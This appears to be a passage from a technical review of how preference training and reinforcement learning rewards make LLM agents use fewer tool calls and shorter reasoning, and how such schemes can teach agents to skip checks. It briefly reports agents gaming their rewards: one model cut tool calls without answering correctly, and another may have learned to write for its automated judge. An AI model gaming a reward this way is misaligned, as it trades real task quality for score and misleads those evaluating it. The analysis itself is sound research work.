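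The usual correction is to average instead of adding. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a language model, describes dividing each log-ratio by the length of the response. The averages are much smaller than the sums, and the developers set β to 5. Lu and colleagues instead sampled the same number of tokens from both responses, and reported improvements of 5% to 12% over ordinary DPO. Chen and Yuille reduce β for pairs with long actions. All three methods change how strongly a pair affects training but keep its label, so an unchecked correct answer is still preferred to a checked one.

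### What happens over several rounds

WebThinker resets its reference model after each round, so the shift toward guessing in the guess-or-check example compounds. At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by 1.58, and the share of attempts with a check falls from 50% to 39% after one round, 29% after two, and 1% after ten. At β = 0.1, the share falls to 1% after one round and to about one attempt in 9,000 after two.

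By then the training data hardly contain the comparison. If 1% of attempts include a check and the agent makes three attempts per question, 97% of questions produce no attempt with a check. After the second round, a set of 3,000 questions would produce about one such attempt. Even if checking had become worth the penalty, for example because the questions were harder, the agent would have almost no pairs from which to learn this.

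Theoretical work supports both parts of this argument. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss cannot directly make a good response more likely if that response never appears in a comparison. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) constructs a case in which one update makes an action so unlikely that the model may not sample it again for exponentially many rounds.

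In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse the whole loop, mainly for a close relative of DPO. They prove that when a model's own samples supply the next round's pairs and the model also replaces the reference, training can concentrate nearly all probability on a few responses. This happens when the updates are aggressive and the preferences form a consistent order. A rule that always prefers fewer calls creates such an order among correct attempts. They also identify gentler settings under which training remains stable.

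In experiments, models often lose variety, but not always. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they lose the most on easier tasks with one dominant way to solve them. But the DPO stage slightly increased the variety of a reasoning model's answers on three mathematics and coding tasks.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated DPO on personality traits such as superstitious optimism. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the dispreferred ones from the original. The trait often grew to an extreme when each cycle continued training the last model, as in WebThinker, but this mostly stopped when each cycle restarted from the original model. WebThinker's agent could drift more slowly or in the other direction, because its rule can favour a check that turns a wrong answer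 into a right one, whereas the labels in this study always favoured the newer model.

Restarting would also limit the drift in the guess-or-check example, but only if β is large enough. At β = 1, the agent would still check 39% of its answers no matter how many rounds it went through. At β = 0.1, it would check only 1% after the first round.

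## Other ways to build efficiency into preference data

In the guess-or-check example, the harm came from pairs in which both attempts were correct, because the attempt with the check always lost. Several other designs favour efficient attempts without comparing two correct ones on tool calls. Their own weaknesses mostly come from how developers choose the attempts to compare.

### Tool-Light

Tool-Light is a training method for models that can search and run code. Chen, Dong and Dou applied it mainly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025). They first trained the model to use the tools by having it imitate examples. They then kept only the questions that the original model had answered wrongly without tools, sampled several attempts at each, and trained with DPO.

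In the first stage, the preferred attempt is the correct one with the fewest tool calls, and the dispreferred attempt is a wrong one with more calls. For part of the data, length replaces the call count, so the preferred attempt is the shortest correct one and the dispreferred attempt is a longer wrong one. The preferred attempt should also have low entropy, meaning that the model put most of its probability on a few options for each next token. In a preliminary test, attempts with lower entropy tended to have fewer calls.

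Labeling these pairs by correctness alone would produce the same preferences, so Tool-Light has no efficiency pairs. The call count only determines which attempts enter the data. But because of this selection, the preferred attempt always has fewer calls or less text than the other. The data never includes a pair in which a correct answer is preferred over a wrong guess that took less work.

Later rounds partly supply that comparison. The model attempts the questions again, and Chen and colleagues sort them by difficulty. If at least half of the attempts at a question are correct, they prefer a correct attempt with few calls to the wrong attempt with the most calls. If fewer than a third are correct, they reverse the length criterion and prefer the longest correct chain of thought to the shortest wrong one. They make no pairs from the remaining questions.

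To measure the results, they define two scores. Efficiency divides the model's score on each question, M, by its number of tool calls, T, and averages over the n questions:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_i}{T_i}$$

A correct answer counts 1 if it took one call and 0.5 if it took two. In the guess-or-check example, suppose a guess takes one call and a checked answer takes two. Guessing then scores 0.60 and checking 0.475, although checking is right far more often.

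Necessity is supposed to catch the opposite fault, using tools too little:

$$\text{Necessity} = \mathcal{M}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(N^{\text{in}}_i - N^{\text{co}}_i\big)\right)$$

Here N^in is the number of competing methods that made more calls on a question and got it wrong, and N^co is the number that made fewer calls and got it right. The function 𝓜 rescales the result to between 0 and 1. As defined, the score doesn't penalize too little tool use, because making fewer calls can only raise N^in and lower N^co, and the formula doesn't account for whether the method's own answer was right. An agent that never used a tool would get the highest possible score, even if all its answers were wrong.

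Tool-Light averaged 58.0 across ten benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, against 56.6 for Tool-Star, an earlier method with the same tools. Tool-Star's ten scores are identical to those of Tool-Light's model after imitation and before DPO. The two are probably the same model, so the 1.4-point difference is the gain from DPO. The first DPO stage added 0.8 points, and two later rounds added 0.6.

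| Version | Average score | Efficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.6 | – | – |
| DPO with two later rounds | 58.0 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| DPO with five later rounds | 54.1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Random preferred attempts | 53.6 | – | 0.63 |
| Random dispreferred attempts | 53.9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The last three versions all did worse than imitation alone, so badly chosen pairs were worse than none. Choosing the preferred attempts at random lowered the score by 4.4 points, so the choice of attempts matters. The call count may not be the reason, though, because random selection also drops the entropy criterion and perhaps the requirement to be correct.

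Chen and colleagues suggest that the fall to 54.1 after five rounds happens because useful pairs run out and the model overfits. Efficiency fell by 18% and the average score by only 7%, which suggests that correct answers were taking more tool calls than before. A shift towards guessing therefore looks unlikely.

In one example, Tool-Light runs one program fewer than Tool-Star and still checks its answer. The question is how many whole numbers have a square root between 2 and 3.5. Tool-Star runs one program to square the two bounds and another to confirm the answer, 8. Tool-Light lists the whole numbers from 5 to 12 in its reasoning and runs a program only to confirm the count.

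### DEPO

*DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds efficiency into the loss function as well as the data. It builds on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single attempts labelled desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. The agents work in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "pick up the key". Each step consists of some reasoning and one action.

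They sort the attempts by the score that the environment gives. Desirable attempts have a perfect score in WebShop or at least 0.9 in BabyAI, and undesirable ones score from 0.7 up to 0.9. They then keep only desirable attempts with fewer than seven steps and undesirable attempts with more than seven. Finally, another model rewrites the reasoning, and they ensure that the desirable attempts use fewer tokens per step. The desirable attempts therefore score higher and are shorter before the loss adds any bonus.

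For a desirable attempt τ, the loss at their settings is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = 1 - \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,\big[\,h(\tau) + b(\tau) - z_0\,\big]$$

$$b(\tau) = \frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per step}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

As in DPO, h is the log-ratio of the attempt. z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point, and b is the efficiency bonus, which undesirable attempts do not get.

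According to Chen and colleagues, the bonus gives efficient attempts a larger decision margin and so amplifies their preference score. The gradient doesn't support this explanation. For any given attempt, b is a constant that training can't change. With z₀ held fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta h(\tau)$$

The bonus appears only inside u, so it changes the weight of the update, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), but not its direction. That weight is largest when u is zero. At the start of training, h and z₀ are both zero, so any bonus then moves u away from zero and makes the update smaller.

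The table gives the weight for the paper's settings of β = 0.2 and α₁ = α₂ = 3, assuming 50 tokens per step. The bonus is 0.56 for six steps and 0.81 for four.

| h − z₀ | No bonus | Six steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.248 |
| +10 | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

At the start, the bonus makes almost no difference. Once training has made the attempts more likely, the four-step attempt gets a smaller push than the six-step one, the opposite of what an efficiency bonus should do. The bonus helps shorter attempts only if their log-ratio has fallen well below z₀. To require a larger margin, the loss would have to subtract the constant, which would keep the push strong for longer as the log-ratio rose.

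Chen and colleagues report up to 60.9% fewer tokens, 26.9% fewer steps and a 29.3% better success rate. All three figures come from BabyAI, but from two models and two different comparisons:

| Model | Training | Success rate | Tokens | Steps | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 77% | 836 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| | KTO | 87% | 342 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| | DEPO | 88% | 327 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
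| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation | 47% | 2,062 | 22.5 | 6.0 |
| | KTO | 58% | 1,199 | 22.8 | 5.7 |
| | DEPO | 75% | 893 | 16.7 | 7.0 |

The 60.9% figure is Llama's drop from 836 tokens to 327. KTO without the bonus already lowered the count to 342, so nearly all of the reduction came from KTO and its training data. The other two figures compare Qwen's DEPO and KTO versions. Qwen took fewer steps on average with DEPO, but its successful attempts were longer. The averages imply that failed attempts ran for about 46 steps under both methods, so the whole reduction in steps came from failing less often.

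A jump from 58% to 75% is large for a bonus that barely changes the gradient, and the results have no error bars, so some of the increase may be due to chance. Testing the step bonus alone also gave little sign that it works as intended. With that bonus alone, Llama took more steps than with KTO in both environments (9.3 instead of 9.0 in WebShop and 12.5 instead of 10.1 in BabyAI), while Qwen took slightly fewer in both.

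### ChainPrune

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both the tokens and the steps in a model's reasoning. Their models use no tools, and each paragraph of reasoning counts as a step. They argue that selecting only for fewer tokens breaks the reasoning into many tiny steps. In their example, one solution to 147 + 264 + 189 + 200 takes 242 tokens and 13 steps, while another takes 348 tokens and 6 steps, the last three of which check the result.

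They sample 16 solutions to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems and merge paragraphs that mean the same thing. This lets them join the beginning of one solution to a shorter ending from another. From the results they choose the preferred solution as follows:

1. If one correct solution has both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps, choose it.
2. Otherwise, set aside every correct solution that another one beats on both counts, and choose the remaining solution with the fewest tokens.

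Barring ties, the rule always chooses the solution with the fewest tokens, because no other solution can beat it on both steps and tokens. For the sum above, it would choose the 13-step solution. The number of steps affects only the merging and the choice of the dispreferred solution, which is either correct with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens, or wrong with more steps and more tokens.

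ChainPrune uses efficiency pairs, but only when the difference is large. Pan and colleagues report average reductions of 28.1% in tokens and 26.8% in steps, counting only correct answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose at least slightly on all five benchmarks.

They also tested a simpler recipe, taken from the Kimi k1.5 model. It prefers the shortest correct solution to a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or to a longer wrong one. With ordinary DPO, these pairs lowered accuracy. The same pairs did no such harm when the loss included an extra imitation term, −log π(y_w), which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred solution. The table gives results for two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH500:

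| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| Shortest-solution pairs, DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| Same pairs, DPO and imitation term | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |
| ChainPrune | 58.3% | 5,688 | 93.0% | 2,170 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 31.3% to 17.0% with the simpler recipe and ordinary DPO. Pan and colleagues explain that the two solutions in such pairs are often very similar, so DPO lowers the probability of both. A drop in accuracy after training on efficiency pairs can therefore come from the loss function, even if the preferred solutions leave out nothing important.

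Three other language models then looked for faults in the reasoning on MATH500. Their count of invalid reflections (self-checking that achieves nothing) fell from 124 to 47, and their count of redundant steps fell from 132 to 45. They did not count useful self-checking, so the training may have removed some of that too.

### Labels that leave efficiency out

Some developers want to remove one particular kind of bad tool call and have no need to count calls. NVIDIA tested DPO on its model Nemotron 3 Nano because the model sometimes tried to call tools that it didn't have. The developers sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science questions and labelled them under three conditions:

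- With tools available, they preferred correct solutions to wrong ones.
- With no tools available, they again went by correctness.
- In a further set without tools, they marked any solution that tried to call one as dispreferred.

When tools are available, the number of calls never affects the label, so a useful check isn't penalized. After only 50 training steps, the share of GPQA answers with an impossible tool call fell from 8.3% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. On AIME 2025, that share fell from 1.25% to zero, and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. Both tests ran without tools, so they don't show whether the model also became more reluctant to use tools it had. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning had worked about as well.

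Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) break ties in the opposite direction from WebThinker in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*. Their agent writes long answers from web searches. They sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini score them for clarity and insight. For half of the questions, o3-mini also scored factuality by comparing each answer with key points from pages that search users had clicked.

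The answer with the highest total score becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the dispreferred one. Ties for the highest score are broken in favor of the answer with the most searches, and ties for the lowest in favor of the one with the fewest. Yamada and colleagues then discard every pair whose scores differ by less than 0.3, which leaves 983 pairs. No remaining pair is therefore ranked by search count alone, although preferred answers average 1.37 searches and dispreferred ones 1.11.

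They compared the agent before and after training on 100 new questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 6.71 | 8.18 |
| Insight | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Factuality | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Searches per question | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Answers with citation errors | 6% | 9% |

The tie-breaker may not reliably increase searches. When the required score difference was 0.5, the preferred answers in the data still averaged more searches than the rejected ones (1.36 against 1.10), but the trained agent made only 1.05 per question. When the required difference was 0.7, it made 1.23.

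The quality gains also call for some caution, because the same scoring method labelled the preference pairs and judged the final answers. The agent may have learned to write answers that o3-mini scores highly. Clarity improved most, while factuality, the only score that relies on outside material, barely changed.

### Pairs about a single decision

If two attempts differ in many ways, DPO can learn from any of those differences. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) removes this ambiguity for a fact-checking agent that divides a long text into claims, searches for evidence when needed, and marks each claim as supported or unsupported.

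Each pair starts from an attempt in which the agent had found enough evidence but still gave a wrong verdict. The original attempt is the dispreferred one, and the preferred one is a copy that is identical except for the corrected verdict. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the reverse, so the agent can't reduce its loss much by giving one verdict more often.

The loss also counts only the verdict tokens. In the notation of DPO, the log-ratio becomes

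$$h^{M}(y) = \sum_{t} m_t\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where m_t is 1 for a verdict token and 0 for any other. Without this mask, the text after a changed verdict would still affect the loss. The words are the same in both attempts, but their probabilities depend on the verdict that comes before them.

For the Qwen2.5-7B version of the agent, this training reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted as supported from 38.5% to 34.2%. Macro-F1, which weights both verdicts equally, rose slightly from 71.8 to 72.3. Call count and length are identical within every pair, so they can't explain the labels.

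For the same reason, the agent can't learn from the pairs to search less. It learns this from 1,447 demonstrations, in which a stronger model groups related claims, searches only for groups with an uncertain claim, and reuses the evidence. The version built from Qwen3-8B averaged 3.1 searches per text, while the lowest average among the earlier search-based systems that Zheng and colleagues tested was 15.6. When they removed the grouping on one benchmark, searches rose from 4.1 to 6.4 and macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 71.8. Grouping removed duplicate searches, so it didn't reduce accuracy.

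Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BOUND*, also compare single decisions, but theirs concern what a search agent should do next. Both options in a pair start from the same question, history and evidence. A stronger model acts as the teacher and builds the pairs in two ways:

- If the agent's final answer was wrong, the teacher looks for steps that were mistakes given what the agent knew at the time. Its corrected step beats the agent's original one.
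- If the final answer was right and the evidence supported it, answering at that point beats one more search, which the teacher writes as an example of an unnecessary step.

Shared history keeps earlier searches from influencing the label. In the second kind of pair, however, the call count still matches the label exactly, because answering is always preferred to searching. Unlike WebThinker's pairs, these require the evidence to support the answer, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify.

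Niu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,424 such pairs. On Bamboogle, whose questions require several linked facts, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 28.8% to 42.4%, compared with 36.8% when the model was trained to imitate the teacher's complete attempts. On the harder BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 29.6%, compared with 24.8% for imitation. Comparing single decisions therefore worked better than imitating whole attempts, but separating the effect of the pairs from that of the loss would require a test against DPO on whole attempts.

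### What each design can mistake for efficiency

The guess-or-check example shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Suppose again that an unchecked attempt is right 60% of the time and a checked one 95%, independently. Suppose also that the check adds enough reasoning to meet ChainPrune's thresholds. The table gives the preferred attempt under each rule:

| Rule | Both right (57%) | Only unchecked right (3%) | Only checked right (38%) |
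|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker | unchecked | unchecked | checked |
| Tool-Light, first stage | no pair | unchecked | no pair |
| ChainPrune | unchecked | unchecked | no pair |
| Correctness only | no pair | unchecked | checked |

Tool-Light's first stage avoids pairing two correct attempts, but every remaining pair favours the attempt without a check, as do ChainPrune's pairs. Both rules leave out wrong attempts that are shorter than the correct one, so in the resulting data extra work looks like a sign of error. Real data will be less one-sided, because wrong attempts often contain many useless calls and can lose to a correct attempt that includes a check. Tool-Light's later rounds also bring back some of the missing pairs.

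DEPO's labels can reflect how easy a task is rather than how efficient the attempt was. WebThinker compares attempts at the same question, so difficulty is held constant. DEPO labels each attempt separately, and an attempt can count as desirable only if it takes fewer than seven steps. A task that needs at least eight steps can therefore supply undesirable examples but no desirable ones, and the agent may learn to stop early on tasks that need more work.

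Yamada and colleagues' rule carries the opposite risk. An answer can win a tie because of a search that added nothing, so the agent may learn to run extra searches that provide no new information.

BOUND depends on the teacher's judgement of when there is enough evidence. If the teacher misses a gap, it labels a necessary check as an unnecessary search. Before each judgement, the teacher writes a short summary of the search so far, including what information is still missing. Niu and colleagues inspected 50 of these summaries and found that most errors were in describing the missing information and in assessing whether the search had gone off course.

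## Penalties subtracted from a numerical reward

Online reinforcement learning uses numerical scores, so a developer can choose how much to subtract for each extra tool call or thousand tokens of reasoning, which preference pairs don't allow. However, a common training method often cancels this penalty before the model learns from it.

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt's score, r, with the scores of the other attempts at the same question, and converts it into an advantage, A:

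$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Here r̄ is the mean score of the group of attempts, and d is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

### Scoring the length of the reasoning

Three widely used methods discourage long answers in different ways. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied all three to the same models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In the formulas below, c(y) is 1 if answer y is correct and 0 if wrong, and |y| is its length in tokens.

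ThinkPrune stops the model after L tokens and grades whatever it has written by then:

$$r(y) = c(y \text{ cut off at } L)$$

A correct answer earns the full reward if the attempt finishes within the time limit, however long it took. Checking the answer therefore doesn't reduce the reward unless it pushes the attempt past the limit, which makes even a right answer count as a failure.

L1 states a target length b in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and deducts points for missing it in either direction:

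$$r(y) = c(y) - \alpha\,\big|\,b - |y|\,\big|$$

The target varies at random during training, so users of the finished model can choose how long it reasons. An answer well short of the target also loses points, so L1 is a length penalty only when the target is low. If α were 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens would subtract 0.3 points. Missing it by more than 3,333 tokens would subtract more than one point, so a correct answer would score below a wrong one of exactly the right length.

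The reward from Kimi k1.5 compares each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same question, whose lengths are n_min and n_max:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}, \qquad r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 + w\,s_i & \text{if correct} \\ w \min(0, s_i) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weight w sets how much length affects the reward. The shortest correct answer gains half of w, and the longest loses half. A wrong answer loses points for being long but gains none for being short.

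That deduction can reinforce wrong answers when training compares scores within a group. Suppose three attempts are all wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their scores are 0, 0 and −0.5w, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training then makes the two shorter wrong answers more likely, although neither received a bonus for being short. WebThinker's rule avoids this because it makes no pairs from failed attempts. WebThinker also ignores small differences in length, whereas Kimi's formula scales them to the same range as large ones. If the shortest attempt has 1,000 tokens and the longest 1,010, s still runs from 0.5 to −0.5.

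Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, then measured the length of their reasoning on unrelated prediction and decision tasks. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning by 42% and Kimi's reward shortened it by 65%. The difference is consistent with the formulas, since ThinkPrune doesn't reward shortening answers that are already under its limit. The shorter reasoning was usually less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, though it still mostly revealed when a hint had influenced the answer.

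### OTC: the fewest calls that worked

The simplest tool-call penalty subtracts a fixed amount per call. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried adding a score for tool efficiency to the score for correctness, and found that the model raised its total by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Their method, OTC, therefore multiplies the two scores, so a wrong answer gets zero no matter how few calls the model made.

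OTC takes n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, as its estimate of how many calls the question needs. If n is at least 1, the published formula for an attempt with m calls simplifies to

$$r = c \times \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

A correct attempt with n calls scores 1, one with 2n calls scores 0.87, and one with 3n calls scores 0.71. If some correct attempt used no tools, a similar formula applies, and with a limit of four calls, a correct attempt scores 0.87 for one call and 0.5 for four.

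In the guess-or-check example, suppose a guess takes one call and is right 60% of the time, while a checked answer takes two calls and is right 95% of the time. If at least one guess in the group is right, n is 1 and a correct checked answer scores 0.87. Checking then averages 0.82 points, compared with 0.60 for guessing. WebThinker's pairwise ranking, by contrast, favoured guessing over checking.

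Wang and colleagues compared OTC with agents trained for correctness alone. They used GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the agent answers with a search engine, and on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition where it can run code:

| Task | Model size and algorithm | Accuracy without OTC | Accuracy with OTC | Calls without OTC | Calls with OTC |
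|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3B, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| Search | 3B, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Search | 7B, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| Search | 7B, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Code | 1.5B, GRPO | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Code | 7B, GRPO | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The number of calls fell by 29% to 68% in every row. In the search experiments, however, Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so the reward may not account for the whole reduction. The accuracy gains with GRPO may have little to do with better searching, because GRPO training tended to collapse early and OTC delayed the collapse.

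*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy on the AIME as evidence against OTC. That figure matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of only one question out of 30.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) provides a cleaner test of OTC's efficiency term. It trains an agent to check scientific claims against papers, with and without the term, and keeps the other rewards the same. Adding the term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points on two benchmarks, reduced calls per question from 1.05 to 0.74, and halved the average response length. On these tasks, at least, many of the calls and much of the text were unnecessary.

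In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) re-ran OTC on newer models of three sizes. On GAIA, calls fell by 39% to 50% and accuracy rose by less than one point at every size. However, they compared OTC with untrained models, so gains from training on correctness could have hidden a loss from the penalty. On HotpotQA, whose questions are shorter, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. They had to use an early version of the largest model because it later stopped calling tools almost entirely.

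### A call budget that grows with the task

OTC uses the agent's own attempts to estimate how many calls a question needs. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) takes the number from a reference solution instead. Its agents operate simulated services such as a bank, a calendar and an online shop.

Part of their reward is for coverage, the share of the reference solution's steps that the agent completes in a valid order. Coverage alone encourages an agent to make extra calls, since another call may complete a missing step and can't undo a completed one. To counter this, they set a call budget B, based on the number of calls in the reference solution, n:

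$$B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = 0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\ \text{calls} - B)}{B}$$

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two extra calls before any penalty applies. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, and coverage has a weight of 0.5. A seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more of the four steps raises it by 0.125. Counting only these two terms, a seventh call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

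The two extra calls can still lower the reward, because another term, with a weight of 0.2, rewards the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution. If the agent makes the four reference calls and then checks its work with a different tool, that share falls from 100% to 80%, which lowers the reward by 0.04 points. That is more than three times the efficiency penalty for a seventh call, even though the check is within the budget.

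To see what each part of the reward contributed, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with parts removed. The table gives its scores on three tool-use benchmarks:

| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty with no extra calls allowed | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

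In Abdelaziz and colleagues' table, removing the efficiency penalty lowers the total score across the three benchmarks by just under six points, mostly on BFCL. They describe the drop as about nine points, but that is the total drop from keeping the penalty and removing the extra calls from the budget.

The four-point drop on BFCL is some evidence that a penalty can correct the distortion caused by rewarding coverage. But a penalty can easily be too strict. In the last row, where there is no allowance for extra calls, the penalty gave worse results than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, presumably because agents sometimes need to gather information before they act.

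These differences may partly be chance, since Abdelaziz and colleagues report only one score per version. When they had a different model write the training data, the BFCL score of the same 4-billion-parameter model fell by 6.4 points. They don't report call counts, but the penalty shrank towards zero during training in three of their four models, which suggests that those agents made fewer excess calls.

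### SlimSearcher's gated reward

SlimSearcher, a method for training web-research agents, multiplies three factors. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, call the first a gate, because it is zero for a wrong answer and so blocks any reward for efficiency:

$$r = c \times r_{\text{tool}} \times r_{\text{len}}, \qquad r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{1+e^{-\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

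Here m is the number of calls, m_min is the fewest in any correct attempt in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length factor, r_len, has the same form but uses the number of tokens instead of calls.

SlimSearcher's tool factor falls much faster than OTC's:

| Calls compared with the fewest that worked | OTC | SlimSearcher |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
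| 1.5 times as many | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Twice as many | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Three times as many | 0.71 | 0.24 |

This reverses the guess-or-check result. A checked answer with two calls now averages 0.51 points (0.95 × 0.54), against 0.60 for a guess with one call. The length factor would lower the checked answer's score further if the check also made the attempt longer. The penalty for an extra call is mild on longer tasks because the formula depends on proportions. An eleventh call after ten searches lowers the tool factor by only 5%.

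The formula fails when a correct attempt uses no tools. The denominator is then ε, which Xie and colleagues suggest setting to about 0.00000001, so even one call makes δ enormous and the reward practically zero. If a single attempt guesses the answer without searching, every correct attempt that found evidence by searching scores practically the same as a wrong answer. This is probably rare on hard web-research questions.

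In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues started from Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing research agent. They first trained it on short, correct attempts and then applied the gated reward. On GAIA, its tool calls fell from 20.6 to 10.6 per question and its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. Prompting the original agent to avoid repeated checks and limit its calls reduced them only to 18.7 per question, and accuracy fell to 66.3%.

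They also ran the comparison that is missing for WebThinker, using another model, Qwen3-30B. Both versions below went through the same first stage and then reinforcement learning, and only one had the efficiency factors in its reward:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calls without | Calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 78.0% | 77.0% | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| BrowseComp | 33.9% | 32.8% | 74.1 | 47.2 |
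| GAIA | 64.1% | 69.9% | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.3% | 27.8% | 31.1 | 19.5 |

The efficiency factors removed between 21% and 37% of the calls. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on three benchmarks and rose by almost six on GAIA. That is a good trade for most uses, although the results don't distinguish calls made for checking from other calls. The correctness gate was essential. Without it, the agent averaged 0.07 calls per question on GAIA and answered 13.6% of the questions correctly.

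### How a small penalty becomes a large one

GRPO can magnify a small penalty per tool call because it divides by the spread of the scores. A penalty meant to encourage efficiency only when attempts are otherwise equal can then have more influence than intended.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, all correct, four with one call and four with three. If each call costs 0.01 points, the scores are 0.99 and 0.97. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If each call costs 0.5 points, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. With a price of λ per call, the general calculation is

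$$A = \frac{(1-\lambda) - (1-2\lambda)}{\lambda} = +1, \qquad A = \frac{(1-3\lambda) - (1-2\lambda)}{\lambda} = -1$$

The size of the penalty cancels out, and its shape makes no difference here either. Among these eight attempts, OTC's tool factors would be 1 and 0.71, and SlimSearcher's would be 1 and 0.24. If nothing else in the score varied, dividing by the spread would turn both pairs into +1 and −1.

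Training discourages an extra check more strongly when fewer attempts in the group make one. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but seven make two calls and one makes a third call to check its answer. The attempt with the check gets an advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38. If only correctness counted, a wrong answer among seven right ones would also get −2.65. Training therefore discourages the extra check as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer, even if the penalty for the extra call is only a hundredth of a point.

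The result is very different when the group mixes right and wrong answers. In the next table, each row stands for two of the eight attempts:

| Attempts | Advantage at 0.01 per call | Advantage at 0.5 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one call | +1.02 | +1.41 |
| Correct, three calls | +0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong, one call | −0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong, three calls | −1.02 | −1.41 |

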